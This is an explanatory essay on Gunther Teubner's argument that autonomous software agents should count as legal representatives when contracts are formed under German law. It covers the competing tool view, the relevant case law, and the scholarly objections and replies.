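# Gunther Teubner on software agents as legal representatives in contract formation

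## Before the proposal: contracts, representatives and software as a tool

Gunther Teubner (born 1944) is a German scholar of private law and legal sociology, for many years a professor at the University of Frankfurt. He answers the question of whose declaration it is in law when a computer program chooses the other party to a contract, its price or its terms.

A software agent is a program that chooses and acts for a user, for instance by comparing suppliers and placing orders. It counts as autonomous when nobody can predict its choices in detail. The prevailing view among German private lawyers is that only the person or company using the program can be the author of what it declares. Teubner disagrees and bases his alternative on the German Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, BGB), particularly its rules on people who conclude contracts for others.

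### Contracts and representatives under the BGB

A contract ordinarily consists of two matching declarations of intent (Willenserklärungen), an offer and an acceptance. A declaration of intent is a statement or act by which someone undertakes a legal commitment. According to *Der Vertragsschluss*, a chapter of German university teaching material, the parties must agree on the content and also that their arrangement is to be legally binding. Under the BGB, in the English translation on the Federal Ministry of Justice's website, an offer binds the person who makes it unless that person has ruled this out (§ 145). An acceptance that alters the offer counts as a rejection combined with a new offer (§ 150). If the parties have not settled every point on which at least one of them required agreement, there is no contract in case of doubt (§ 154).

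German courts interpret declarations under § 133, which puts the true intention above the literal wording, and § 157, which adds good faith and customary practice. They derive from these two provisions the rule that a declaration addressed to someone else means what the recipient had to understand by it. People can therefore declare something they did not intend, though the rules on mistake sometimes let them withdraw.

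A declaration by a child under seven is void (§§ 104 and 105). From seven until adulthood, a minor has limited capacity to contract and needs a parent's or guardian's consent for any declaration that is not purely to the minor's legal advantage (§§ 106 and 107).

Under § 164, a representative (Stellvertreter) can conclude a contract that takes effect directly for and against another person, the principal. As Kleinschmidt (2012) recalls in *Representation*, the jurist Ernst Rabel called this a "juridical miracle" because one person acts and another acquires the rights and duties. Roman law had no general rule of this kind. For the contract to take effect in this way, the representative must make their own declaration of intent, and make it in the principal's name, either expressly or in circumstances that make this plain, as with a shop assistant. The representative must also have authority,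 meaning the legal power to bind the principal towards others. If these conditions are met, the contract arises between the principal and the other party, and the representative owes nothing under it.

A messenger (Bote) only delivers a declaration that someone else has already made. *Stellvertretung und Drittbezug*, another chapter of the same teaching material, compares the messenger to a "letter on legs". An employee who tells a supplier that the boss orders ten tonnes at €50 is a messenger, but one who haggles over the price and then agrees to it for the boss is a representative. Room for decision usually indicates a representative, but *Stellvertretung und Drittbezug* does not treat it as decisive, because some representatives have such narrow authority that they have nothing left to decide. What counts is how the person appears to the other party. A messenger need not be human, since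 § 120, on incorrect transmission, covers the "person or facilities" used to send a declaration.

Representatives make declarations of their own, but under § 165 BGB they do not need full capacity to contract, and limited capacity does not impair the declaration. A workshop can send its sixteen-year-old apprentice to buy a drill, and the sale binds the workshop without the parents' consent. The apprentice needs no protection, since the consequences fall on the workshop. Schuster, in *The principles of German civil law*, an older English treatise, explains why the BGB needed an express provision. An act of representation must express the representative's own volition, so the act of a person under incapacity would otherwise have no effect. The exception covers only limited capacity, so a six-year-old can carry a message but cannot represent anyone. This makes § 165 difficult to apply to software,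 because the provision lowers the threshold for people whose capacity is incomplete, and the BGB does not recognise a program as a person at all.

Authority is also distinct from the principal's internal instructions. A principal grants authority by a declaration to the representative or to the other party (§ 167), and what the representative may do under an employment contract is a separate matter. Kleinschmidt (2012), in *Authority of Agents*, traces the separation to nineteenth-century scholars, including Rudolf von Jhering and Paul Laband, and explains that it lets outsiders concern themselves only with the external side. *Stellvertretung und Drittbezug* gives the example of a chief buyer of raw materials who pays €55 a tonne. If his authority is unrestricted and only his employment contract forbids him to pay more than €50, the purchase contract binds his employer, who can only take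 the matter up with him. If the employer has limited the authority itself to purchases at €50, the buyer acts as an unauthorised representative (falsus procurator) and the employer is not a party to any contract. A price ceiling in the settings of a purchasing program raises the same question of whether it limits authority or is only an internal instruction, with the added difficulty that the seller usually cannot see the settings.

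### The tool view and its best case

The prevailing German view treats software as a tool and applies none of these rules on representation to it. On this view, the user makes the declaration and the program is the means, much like a telephone or a pen. Teubner (2019) reports in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte* that supporters maintain this even where a software agent decides about the contract autonomously, a position he calls an untenable fiction.

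The view is stronger than the comparison with a pen suggests, because it does not depend on the user knowing about each contract. When a company selects a purchasing program, gives it a task, connects it to an account and lets suppliers treat the program's orders as the company's own, it has decided to do business that way and accepts the results in advance. The human will that the law requires is present, but it was exercised earlier and in a more general form. Forster and Rieder (2021) allow for this in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte*, writing that a declaration of intent in principle presupposes human conduct, which may be prior conduct.

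The law of declarations also supports treating software as a tool. It interprets a declaration from the recipient's point of view, so a declaration can count as the user's even if the user does not know its details. A manager who signs a pile of letters unread, for example, has still made the declarations in them. Likewise, a supplier who receives an order from the company's system has good reason to take it for the company's order. Balke and Eymann (2008) point out in *The Conclusion of Contracts by Software Agents* that this approach has a practical advantage, because a user bound by every output has a strong incentive to make sure the program works properly. The supplier also always has a contracting party it can identify and sue, and the legislature need not create a new kind of legal subject.

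The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, reasoned along these lines in *Flugticketbuchung unter Einsatz elektronischer Kommunikationsmittel*, its judgment of 16 October 2012 (X ZR 37/12). A man had booked return flights for two on an airline's website, from Dresden via Frankfurt to Larnaca in Cyprus. He gave his own name for the first passenger and typed "noch unbekannt" ("not yet known") in both name fields for the second. The booking form carried a notice that names could not be changed after booking and had to match the passengers' identity documents. The airline's system confirmed the booking the same day, with the second passenger listed as "Mr. Noch unbekannt", and the airline debited €365.42 for both passengers. When the customer telephoned with the missing name, the airline treated this as a change of name and told him that he could only cancel and book again.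 He flew alone, then sued for the second fare and for the compensation EU law grants passengers who are refused carriage.

The lower courts dismissed the claim. The Federal Court held that the website only invited offers, and that the customer made one by filling in the form. An automated reply can in principle be an acceptance if it announces that the company will carry out the order without reservation, rather than just acknowledging receipt. Although the customer's entry and the airline's confirmation appeared to match, the court refused to base its interpretation on how the computer had processed them. The person or company using a computer system to communicate makes or receives the declaration, not the system itself. The declaration's content therefore depends on how a human addressee may understand it in good faith.

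On this reading, the airline had to take the entry as an attempt to reserve the right to name a companion later, rather than as a name. Its notice had excluded any such right, and the customer had no reason to read the automatic confirmation as granting it. The two sides had never agreed on the second passenger, so there was no contract for the second seat, and the court ordered the airline to repay €182.71, half of what it had collected. The claim for compensation failed because there was no confirmed booking for that seat.

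This is good authority for the tool view, within limits. The human addressee was notional, because the airline's system had answered automatically and the airline, to save money, had not installed any check on the names. The court was thus willing to attribute declarations to a company even though nobody there had considered the individual transaction. But the system had no choice to make and simply copied two words into a confirmation. "Means of communication" fairly describes a booking form like that, but the judges did not have to consider whether it also describes a program that selects the flight and negotiates the fare.

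### From fixed rules to learning systems

The tool view is most convincing for a vending machine. The owner stocks it and sets the prices, and so determines which contracts it can conclude. Much business software is similar. Suppose a program orders 500 screws from one supplier, at list price, whenever stock falls below 100. Nobody in the company knows when the next order will go out, but anyone who reads the rule can tell what it will contain. The user's advance acceptance therefore has definite content, and each order carries out a decision that a person has made.

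A program may also look for suppliers itself, weigh price against delivery times in the light of earlier deals, and bargain. Forster and Rieder describe systems that change their own rules of behaviour as they learn, and whose decisions are not necessarily foreseeable. Their example from existing practice is high-frequency trading, in which an algorithm determines the timing, number and volume of orders and whether, exceptionally, a human should take over. The user of a learning system can still be said to have accepted its results in advance, but that acceptance covers whatever the program produces and fixes neither partner nor price. Some writers have compared this to a form signed in blank, where the signatory answers for what another person fills in; Forster and Rieder cite Friedemann Kainer and Lydia Förster as rejecting the comparison. Forster and Rieder conclude that a very high degree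 of autonomy can, in an individual case, put the attribution to the user in doubt.

A court can still hold the user to the contract, but it is harder to explain why the user is bound. German law recognizes general consent to choices that someone else will make later, usually in the form of a grant of authority to a representative.

Fairness is a separate worry. Tom Allen and Robin Widdison, whom Balke and Eymann quote, doubted whether it is reasonable to bind a trader to unexpected messages "just because it was theoretically possible that the computer would produce them". They had in mind a counterparty who realises that a message does not reflect what the trader wants and takes advantage of it. German law can deal with much of this through interpretation. A recipient who can see that the other side does not mean what its system has sent cannot insist on the literal text. The man with the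 unnamed companion could not rely on his confirmation for much the same reason. The objection is stronger when the output looks normal and is merely a bad bargain.

Because § 120 extends to technical facilities, an email program, or an order form that a person has completed, can be classed as a messenger. This classification fails once the program generates the content, because a messenger must have somebody else's finished declaration to deliver. When the user starts the program, there is no price, no partner and often no decision to buy. The program produces these later, and as Forster and Rieder put it, there is then no declaration by another person to transmit. The same difficulty affects one common version of the tool view, in which the software merely transmits the user's will.

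### Three options in the 2000s

Before Teubner made his proposal, an international debate had already produced three ways of treating a software agent in law: as a tool, as a legal person, or as a representative under the law of agency. Tina Balke and Torsten Eymann, two information systems researchers at the University of Bayreuth, surveyed that debate in 2008. The tool view had the widest support among legal writers, and legislation in the United States and Canada had adopted it.

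Legal personality would give a software agent rights and duties. Its declarations would then be valid as its own, with little change to contract theory, and its liability would reduce users' risk. Balke and Eymann nevertheless thought legal personality inappropriate at the time. They doubted that programs make conscious moral decisions or have the kind of social will that people ascribe to organisations. A legal person also needs assets from which to pay its debts, and it must be identifiable, which is difficult when the software and hardware are spread over several sites with different owners. A public register might solve the identification problem, but traders could get the same result more cheaply through agreements among themselves.

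Treating the program as a representative appealed to many writers because it matches what the program does. The American writer John Fischer argued that computers which deal with each other without human awareness perform the same function as human agents with similar instructions, and that the law should treat them identically. American law requires an agent to consent to the role, though not to have contractual capacity, and Fischer could supply that consent only through a legal fiction. In civil-law countries such as Germany, a representative does not need full capacity, but must be a person under the law and have some minimum ability to understand and to will the transaction.

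Ian Kerr, a Canadian law professor, suggested getting round this by applying only the external part of agency law, which governs the relation between the principal and the other party, and leaving out the relation between the principal and the software. Balke and Eymann objected that a user would then have no recourse against a program that went beyond its task. They found the agency solution attractive but unavailable under the law as of February 2008.

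## 2006 to 2018: Teubner's case for treating software agents as representatives

Teubner came to software agents through the more general question of why societies treat nonhumans as persons. *Rights of Non-humans?* (Teubner, 2007), the lecture version of a 2006 article, began with the rats of Autun. In 1522 an ecclesiastical court charged them with destroying the barley crop and appointed a jurist, Barthélemy Chassenée, to defend them. The court could not settle how much time the rats should have to appear, so it adjourned indefinitely and they won by default. Records survive of more than two hundred animal trials in Western Europe between the ninth and nineteenth centuries.

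Modern science and philosophy left the human individual as the only plausible actor. Lawyers still treat companies and states as legal persons, but writers influenced by economics tend to regard such a person as shorthand for a bundle of contracts between individuals. Teubner saw this consensus challenged both by environmental campaigners, who were demanding rights for animals and trees, and by computer programs, which had begun to conclude contracts.

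### Personification under uncertainty

In explaining legal persons, Teubner stressed that treating a thing as a partner helps people deal with it when they cannot see its workings. They cannot calculate its behaviour from causes, but they can make a move, watch the response and adjust, without knowing any more about its inner workings than before. Economists had instead explained legal persons by lower transaction costs, and sociologists by the advantages of pooling resources.

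Suppose a buyer bargains with a supplier's pricing program. He cannot work out how it weighs stock levels against his past orders, and perhaps its developer cannot either. He can still offer €45, get a counteroffer of €49, and make a new offer for a larger quantity.

Teubner broke this attitude down into three presumptions, which he also called fictions. People treat the thing as a black box and learn about it from its reactions. They assume that each side's choice depends on the other's, a relation sociologists call double contingency. They also assume that they can address the thing and that it will process what they tell it much as a human would. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had described a similar attitude, the "intentional stance", as a way of predicting rational action. Teubner's version does not depend on rationality, since it concerns how people orient their own conduct. Teubner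 granted that personification is only one way of reducing uncertainty and works only under certain conditions.

### The comparison with companies

A company can buy, sell and break contracts even though it has no mind. Teubner explained this with the work of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, for whom a collective actor is "not a group of people but a series of messages". Two conditions turn a series of messages into an actor. The messages must refer to the organisation itself, which gives it a self-description, and people must treat events as the actions of the organisation described this way. An order on company letterhead meets both conditions. The supplier treats it as the company's order regardless of who typed it, even after that employee has left and the shareholders have sold their shares.

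On this theory, society makes an entity an actor by treating certain events as its acts, whether or not the entity has a mind, a soul or empathy. Markets do this for firms, and Teubner thought the international system of war and peace does it for states.

Luhmann went no further than organisations, but Teubner saw no compelling reason to stop there. He borrowed the term "actant" from the French sociologist Bruno Latour for things that take part in action without having everything people expect of a human or a company. In the lecture he still held that only humans and social systems have the full capacity to communicate, so the law would have to ask less of other non-humans.

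By 2019 Teubner was making a stronger claim, which drew on Luhmann's theory of communication. In that theory, communication takes place when someone understands an event as an utterance that carries information. Teubner argued that a program's answer to a query meets this definition, so people and algorithms form a genuine but lopsided social system. His claim concerns the exchange and leaves open whether the program has anything like experience.

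The comparison with companies shows that something without a mind can be an actor in law. It helps less in deciding whether software should be one, because people ordinarily make a company's declarations on its behalf. Teubner anticipated part of this objection by insisting that the people are not what makes the company an actor. A reader who does not accept Luhmann's account of organisations has less reason to accept the extension to software.

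### Contracts with machines before 2018

Private lawyers had already faced a milder form of the problem. German lawyers argued at length about whether someone who boards a tram and uses its ticket machine, without speaking to anyone, has made a contract. Under the doctrine of de facto contracts, it is enough that the passenger actually enters into a standardised transaction, whatever the passenger intended. The jurist Heinrich Lehmann called this doctrine a "nuclear bomb of legal thought". Most lawyers came to prefer the rules on unjust enrichment, under which a passenger without a valid contract has still gained a ride and must pay the contractual price for it. Teubner thought that all such approaches reduced what the law requires of the parties' minds, and that the less conspicuous ones did so behind a technical rule.

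North American legislation dealt with software more openly. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an American model statute, lets electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the terms. A party therefore cannot avoid the contract by pleading that it never intended to make one. Teubner thought this generous rule still left lawyers to decide what kind of actor a program is. The law of fraud and mistake depends on what someone believed or intended, and when two programs deal with each other, it is unclear whose belief or intention that could be. He asked whether the "cognitive qualities" of a program could take the place of a human representative's psychological ones, and left the question largely open.

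Teubner was already sure that non-human actors should not all have the same status. Latour had imagined admitting them to one collective, but Teubner expected their properties to vary with the setting, so that an entity might count as an actor in a market but not in politics. This prepared the way for partial legal capacity, a legal status limited to particular functions. Malte-Christian Gruber, also at Frankfurt, worked on the same idea in the years between Teubner's two articles. Gruber's *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects* describes actors made up of both people and things, whose artificial components can sometimes appear as independent agents.

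### Three conditions of legal autonomy

Teubner published the full case in 2018 in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, an article in the German private-law journal *Archiv für die civilistische Praxis*. He condensed it himself in a 2019 text of the same name. He describes software agents as "mathematically formalized information flows" and says that people in business already attribute an identity and the ability to act to them. Not every program qualifies, so he needed a test for autonomy.

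Other disciplines offered plenty of candidates, including the ability to think, to learn, to pursue goals of one's own, or even to have a digital conscience. Teubner holds that the law must choose its criterion for its own purposes. A demanding criterion would defeat one of them, which is to compensate people for losses. If the rules applied only to programs that rewrite themselves, for instance, victims of less sophisticated agents would get nothing. He therefore settles on decision under uncertainty and gives three conditions:

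1. The agent's programming requires it to decide between alternatives.
2. It must make the decision by optimising several criteria.
3. A programmer can neither explain its behaviour afterwards nor predict it, and can only correct it after the event.

The program that reorders screws by a fixed rule does not meet the first condition. A program that collects ten quotations and takes the cheapest has alternatives but only one criterion, and anyone with the quotations can work out the result. A purchasing agent that weighs price against delivery time and reliability, and has learned the weights from thousands of earlier deals, can meet all three conditions.

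In his English summary, *Digital Personhood?*, Teubner instead calls agents autonomous when they no longer merely react to stimuli but "pursue their own goals" and make unpredictable decisions. The three conditions suit commercial software better, since a purchasing agent normally has the goals its user gave it and itself decides how to trade them off.

The third condition is the least stable. It depends on what a programmer can know, so a better method of explaining a model's choices could take an agent out of the category even if the agent itself hadn't changed. A supplier also can't tell from an order whether the buyer's program meets the condition. Teubner accepts that autonomy is a matter of degree and that the law has to draw a line, but drawing it here will sometimes require expert evidence about the software.

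### From delegation to representation

Teubner's contract argument starts from the fact that a company delegates a decision when it lets an autonomous agent choose the supplier and negotiate the price. The company no longer controls the content of the particular contract, and by the third condition neither does the programmer.

Under the tool view, the user is still the one who made the declaration. Teubner calls this a fiction because it treats the user as the author of a decision the user delegated to software. He most sharply criticizes supporters of this view who argue from free will and human dignity that any legal status for software would be unconstitutional. He replies that if delegating such decisions to algorithms violates the constitution, the practice ought to be illegal. In his view, lawyers cannot quietly allow it and then treat the resulting contracts as though no delegation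 had taken place.

This is a good reply to the argument from dignity. It has less force against the more careful tool view, which relies on the user's advance acceptance without claiming that the user chose the price. Calling this view a fiction does not settle whether such an acceptance is definite enough. Teubner himself had described personification as resting on fictions, so his construction is better only if its fictions match what traders do. He says that they do, because the law would then follow the agent's real function in business.

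The next step is to let the agent make the declaration on its own legal responsibility but in the name of its principal, the company that uses it, as a human buyer would. The order then doesn't need a finished human decision behind it, as it would under the rules on messengers.

A software agent would need some legal capacity to act as a representative, since the BGB recognises only persons in that role. It would not need the capacity to own the goods or pay for them, because a representative acquires no rights or obligations under the contract. Teubner would therefore give it only the capacity to act as a representative (Stellvertretungsfähigkeit), by analogy with the existing rules. The closest is § 165, which lets an underage apprentice bind the workshop, though it covers only human beings and would have to be extended to software.

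### Awareness of declaring

Teubner considers the most important objection to be that software lacks the mental elements of a declaration. The main one is awareness of declaring (Erklärungsbewusstsein), the knowledge that one's conduct has legal significance. For example, a visitor to an auction might raise a hand to greet a friend, and the auctioneer might take it for a bid. If the law required actual awareness, the visitor would have made no declaration.

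According to Teubner, the Federal Court of Justice has replaced this psychological requirement with two objective standards. One is a social norm that determines whether others may understand the conduct as a binding declaration. The other is a duty to recognise that norm, which the person acting must not negligently breach. At the auction, a court would ask what a raised hand means in that room and whether the visitor should have known, without needing to establish what the visitor was thinking.

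Teubner concludes that programmers can build knowledge of such norms into software. A purchasing agent can, for example, label a request for prices as non-binding and send the words "we order" only when quantity, price and delivery date are settled. It can also classify an incoming message as an offer or mere advertising. He thus answers the question he had left open in the lecture by treating the mental element as a matter of correct performance.

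The first standard applies easily to software because it concerns what recipients may understand. The second is harder to apply because negligence means failing to take care that one could have taken, and it is strange to say this of a program. If the carelessness is really the developer's or the user's, the inquiry returns to human conduct, as supporters of the tool view want. Teubner can answer that negligence has become a largely objective matter of meeting an expected standard. He makes a similar point about liability for helpers, where he expects the subjective requirements to cause even less trouble.

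### One purchase under both views

A machine builder sets up an autonomous purchasing agent and allows it to buy up to 100 parts at no more than €50 each. The agent compares several suppliers, chooses one with a short delivery time, bargains the price down from €51 to €48 per part, and orders 100 parts in the machine builder's name. The supplier accepts the order, although nobody at the machine builder has seen it.

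On the tool view, the machine builder itself ordered 100 parts for €4,800. It exercised its will when it configured the program, and the order carried out that will. The settings show that the company accepted such a result in advance. The supplier could understand the order only as the company's, and a court would interpret it the same way.

In Teubner's view, the machine builder gave its agent authority within a limit, and the agent later made a separate offer of its own when it chose this supplier and this price. The offer named the machine builder as buyer and stayed within the limit, so it takes effect for and against the machine builder under the rules on representation. The agent is not a party to the contract, and the supplier cannot claim the €4,800 from it.

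The supplier gets the same contract with the same debtor either way. Teubner's account also explains where the price came from, and it treats the program like an employee who had done the same bargaining. That gain is modest given that it requires a new legal status. In *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten*, the legal scholar Marietta Auer (2019) considers partial capacity unnecessary.

Teubner also bases his case for the status on the performance of contracts. When a company uses a human helper to perform a contract, it is liable for the helper's breaches under § 278 BGB even if it is not itself at fault. If it gives the same task to an autonomous software agent, the company is liable under the prevailing view only for its own breach, and the customer may be left with the loss. Teubner calls this a responsibility gap. He argues that equal treatment requires the company to be liable for the agent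 as it would be for the human helper, and that this too presupposes that the agent has limited legal capacity.

### The place of representation among three risks

Representation addresses only one of the three risks Teubner distinguishes. The autonomy risk arises when an identifiable agent makes its own decisions, and for this he proposes the limited capacity just described. The association risk arises when people and software work together so closely that nobody can sensibly separate their contributions. Here the human-machine association itself would become the contracting party, whereas under the rules on representation the principal does. The network risk arises when many algorithms interact and nobody can identify an actor or a chain of causes. Here he wants the law to create risk pools whose members are liable together, if necessary against their will. The three solutions can coexist.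 The first applies to the machine builder's agent as long as it buys on its own, but the second would fit better if the company's buyers and the program worked out every order together.

In *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, Beckers and Teubner (2023) rename the risks assistance, hybridity and interconnectivity, and illustrate each with a case. For assistance, they use a Hong Kong investor's $23 million claim against a broker over losses made by a trading computer. For hybridity, they use a partly invented case in which journalists and software sift leaked documents together and accuse the wrong people. For interconnectivity, they use the American "flash crash" of 2010, in which similarly programmed trading algorithms reinforced one another. They reject a single legal status for software in all three situations, whether as a tool or as an e-person (a software entity with full legal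 personality, its own assets and its own liability). For contracts concluded by a digital assistant, they keep the original solution of treating the software as a representative. Their later German book, *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, presents electronic agents as representatives under the heading "our solution".

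## 2019 to 2026: objections to partial legal capacity, and the replies

On 30 September 2019 the Verfassungsblog, a German online forum for legal debate, published a short version of Teubner's argument together with a reply by Marietta Auer. The sociologist Alfons Bora and the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn joined in over the next two days. Auer made the most fundamental criticism, arguing that partial legal capacity was unnecessary and unsuited to the risks Teubner had described.

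### From communication to legal status

Teubner had argued that companies and software agents are actors because society attributes actions to a chain of messages. Auer replies that no legal status follows from this. Some theories describe software as an actor to loosen the boundary between persons and things, but this cannot prove that software "actually" acts. Even if people and algorithms do form a genuine social system, the law need not make any part of it a bearer of rights. Otherwise it would have to do the same for ecosystems and communities of plants and animals. Auer adds that she would sooner grant legal capacity to forests, ponds and mudflats than to software.

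Her legal example is product liability. A manufacturer is liable for defective products whatever its legal form, and this liability does not give it legal capacity. The law can therefore hold a collective responsible without creating a legal subject, for instance by adding up the responsibility of individuals or shifting the burden of proof.

This objection overstates what Teubner's theory commits him to. He treats communication as only a precondition for legal status. His reason for granting that status is the work an agent does in business, such as placing orders for someone, which a forest does not do. But this reply works only if the law needs someone other than the user to make the declaration, and supporters of the tool view deny that it does.

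Bora (2019) is much more sympathetic. *Kommunikationsadressen als digitale Rechtssubjekte* describes the move from psychology to chains of messages as almost compelling from a sociologist's perspective. Bora objects to the common claim that humans "ultimately" make the decisions, because the programmer and the operator may both have taken all the care the law requires. In that case, Bora argues, responsibility disappears into the program unless the law attributes the decision to the software.

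He supports this with the linguistic concept of "shifters", words such as "I" and "we" that refer to someone else whenever the speaker changes, and so mark the point to which a message belongs. Bora is interested in whether a program takes its turn in an exchange so that the reference shifts to it. He considers it irrelevant whether the program has a will, because he holds that communication itself produces authorship.

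The machine builder's purchasing software agent writes "we order 100 parts", and "we" means the machine builder. A human buyer would write the same sentence, and lawyers would still regard him as the author of a declaration made for the company. The wording is therefore compatible both with representation and with the view that the agent is a tool. Bora leaves it to lawyers to decide how the law should attribute the declaration and calls himself an interested spectator of their debate. He would also prefer "modalities" of autonomy to Teubner's "degrees", which presuppose a scale, and he finds the concept of action awkward for networks in which nobody can identify an actor.

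In *Digitale Rechtssubjekte, Handlungsfähigkeit und Verantwortung aus philosophischer Sicht* (2019), Misselhorn called Teubner's article pathbreaking and examined its premises about agency and responsibility from a philosophical standpoint. She had argued in her earlier book on machine ethics, *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik* (2018), that a machine can act in a limited, functional sense without being able to bear moral responsibility. That distinction suits the law of representation quite well, since a representative makes the declaration and the principal bears the consequences. It lends less support to Teubner's claim that the agent makes its declaration "on its own legal responsibility".

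### Unpredictability and autonomy

Teubner's legal test for autonomy is whether a software agent makes decisions under uncertainty. Auer thinks this describes a technical risk, like those in structural engineering and road traffic. In private law, autonomy means the ability to shape one's own affairs responsibly by legal means, for example by making binding declarations. She regards it as a principle of legal design, not a risk. She also rejects the idea that growing cognitive abilities must at some point reach a threshold where legal responsibility begins.

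Auer therefore reverses Teubner's argument about human dignity. He had said that anyone who thinks it unconstitutional to delegate decisions to algorithms should demand a ban. She sees no dignity-based reason for a ban, because only humans make autonomous decisions in the legal sense, however unpredictable their software may be.

In setting out the test, Auer describes the agent's decisions as impossible to predict beforehand or correct afterwards. Teubner says that a programmer can correct the agent's behaviour, but *only* afterwards, so somebody can still intervene after a bad purchase. Auer's objection still stands, because she is disputing the inference from unpredictability to autonomy. Teubner's actual claim even strengthens her case slightly, because a person who can correct a program may have a duty to do so.

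Teubner can answer that Auer's definition fits the principal better than the representative. A representative shapes someone else's legal affairs, and a sixteen-year-old apprentice who buys a drill for the workshop exercises hardly any private autonomy of his own. Legally, he needs to make a choice within his authority. Teubner tests for such a choice by requiring the agent to weigh alternatives by several criteria, which a bridge that collapses unexpectedly does not do. The word "autonomy" is still unfortunate, because it suggests more than the test can establish.

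### Whose declaration the objective standard supports

Auer's third objection is that Teubner's argument is circular. Lawyers may apply a rule by analogy only if the new case resembles the regulated one in the respects that matter. A representative makes their own declaration, which includes being aware of making it. Software has no such awareness, and Auer accuses Teubner of deriving it from the analogy that presupposes it. She calls this "Münchhausen logic", after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

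The charge is slightly unfair when put that way. Teubner needs the analogy to representation to establish the software's capacity to represent. For its awareness of declaring, he relies on the objective standard from the case law on people, where it applies without that analogy. Auer anticipates this answer and says it does not help Teubner, because there is no social norm of understanding the output of a digital process as the *software's own* declaration.

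The Federal Court of Justice set out the standard in a 1984 judgment about a savings bank. The bank had written to a customer's supplier that it had assumed a guarantee of DM 150,000. It later explained that it had only meant to mention a guarantee it wrongly believed it had already given. The court held that the letter was still a declaration, because the supplier had understood it as a guarantee and the bank, with due care, could have realised that the supplier might. The bank could have contested the declaration for mistake, but it waited too long.

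Everyone agreed whose letter it was and disputed only whether it counted as a declaration. If a court applies the same standard to the order for 100 parts, it will ask whether the supplier could take the message for a binding offer, and whether the person responsible should have known this. The machine builder's own conduct satisfies both requirements, because it connected a purchasing program to its suppliers and must have known that they would treat the program's messages as orders.

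In Teubner's favour, the agent's message was the only event that the supplier could understand as an offer at €48 per part. But the court in the flight-booking case readily attributed an automatic message to the company behind the system. The objective standard therefore removes an obstacle to Teubner's construction but gives no reason to prefer it. For that, he would need evidence of what traders assume. In their 2024 German book *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, he and Anna Beckers point out that computer scientists have long treated such programs as genuine representatives in a principal-agent relationship. This is evidence of how designers think, but a supplier who receives an order may not see the program that way.

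### Agency without personhood

Other writers use the law of agency but see no need for a new legal status. In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White treat a program as its user's agent, so the user is bound by contracts within the authority he or she has given it. They do not think this requires making the program a person, and refer to Roman slaves, who could do business for their masters although the law did not regard them as persons. In *Cognitive Automata and the Law* (2009), the Italian legal theorist Giovanni Sartor accepts that people may sensibly ascribe intentions to a program when they interpret its messages, but places the legal effects on the user, who chose to delegate the decision to the program.

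Sartor's position is close to the careful form of the tool view, since in both the user's earlier choice justifies the result, but Sartor is more open about who worked out the terms. A German court could follow these writers only by extending the BGB's rules on representation by analogy, as Teubner does. For contract formation alone, Teubner's label of partial legal capacity adds very little, because a judge could apply § 164 to a software agent by analogy without ruling on its status.

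Teubner wants the label for a reason outside contract formation. In the preface to *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, he and Beckers criticise lawyers who give algorithms one status when a contract is made, another when it is performed and a third when strangers suffer harm. They want a status that is consistent across all three fields and matches the software's social role.

*Bridging the Accountability Gap* (2010) had recommended working with existing law at first, introducing limited personhood with strict liability in the medium term, and considering full personhood with "posthuman" rights only in the long term.

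Some German authors look for a solution in the rules on forms signed in blank. For example, someone signs an order form, leaves the price open and gives it to a colleague to complete. If the colleague enters a higher price than agreed, the signatory must still honour the form if the recipient relied on it in good faith. German courts reach this result by analogy with § 172 BGB, which protects people who rely on a written authority. The recipient sees only the signatory's declaration, although someone else determined part of its content.

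The comparison with a blank form captures the user's position rather well. It explains why a company can be the author of an order whose price it never chose, and why the supplier need not worry about the company's internal instructions, without requiring legal capacity for software. But a blank form has a text and visible gaps, whereas the user of a purchasing agent may have left open the goods, the partner and even the decision to buy. The law also already recognises the person who completes the form as able to decide. If the difficulty with software is that it cannot make a legally relevant choice, the comparison simply assumes that it can, and Teubner's opponents make the same objection to his own analogy.

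### Consent to act as an agent

In 2025, American writers were still raising a further objection, that software cannot consent to being anybody's agent. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, a person becomes an agent by agreeing to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Its commentary states that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. John Fischer had already needed a legal fiction to answer this objection.

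The objection has much less force in German law. Under § 167 BGB, the principal grants authority by a unilateral declaration, which the representative does not have to accept. The machine builder's agent can therefore have authority towards suppliers without a contract with the machine builder. A German court could use ordinary means to do what Ian Kerr proposed for the common law, which is to apply only the external side of agency.

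A smaller problem arises when a principal grants authority directly to the representative. The declaration has to reach the representative, and a program cannot legally receive one without some capacity to do so. The machine builder can avoid this problem by addressing the grant to the supplier instead. Otherwise, partial capacity would have to include the ability to receive a grant of authority. *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* therefore discusses "equivalents" to such a grant.

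### Losses for which nobody is liable

Auer and Teubner disagree most sharply about what happens after a contract exists. Suppose the supplier uses its own autonomous agent to plan deliveries. The agent sends the 100 parts to the wrong plant, and the machine builder's production stops for a week. The supplier can prove that it selected, maintained and supervised the program properly. Under the prevailing view the machine builder bears the loss, although § 278 BGB would make the supplier liable for a careless human dispatcher. Teubner calls this a responsibility gap. *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* mentions care robots, automated investment advice and medical expert systems as further cases.

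Auer does not accept that an uncompensated loss is a defect in the law. Damages are the exception, and a contracting party is in principle liable only for breaches it is responsible for. Whoever suffers an accidental loss bears it, under the maxim *casum sentit dominus* ("the owner bears the accident"). She defends this rule because it encourages people to meet their duties without stifling business. Outside contract law, gaps in liability are often deliberate, and most losses probably result from accident in the legal sense. Auer expects lawyers to respond to more complex software with more objective duties of care and new rules on the burden of proof, and thinks they can do so without treating programs as helpers.

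Beckers and Teubner cite the same maxim and call it merciless. In *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* they describe Auer's position as "almost cynical" in view of the new risks. Their stronger argument is economic. If businesses do not pay for the mistakes of autonomous agents, the law subsidises the least controllable part of the technology, and businesses will use too much of it. Stricter duties of care cannot solve this, because an operator who fulfils them all still pays nothing.

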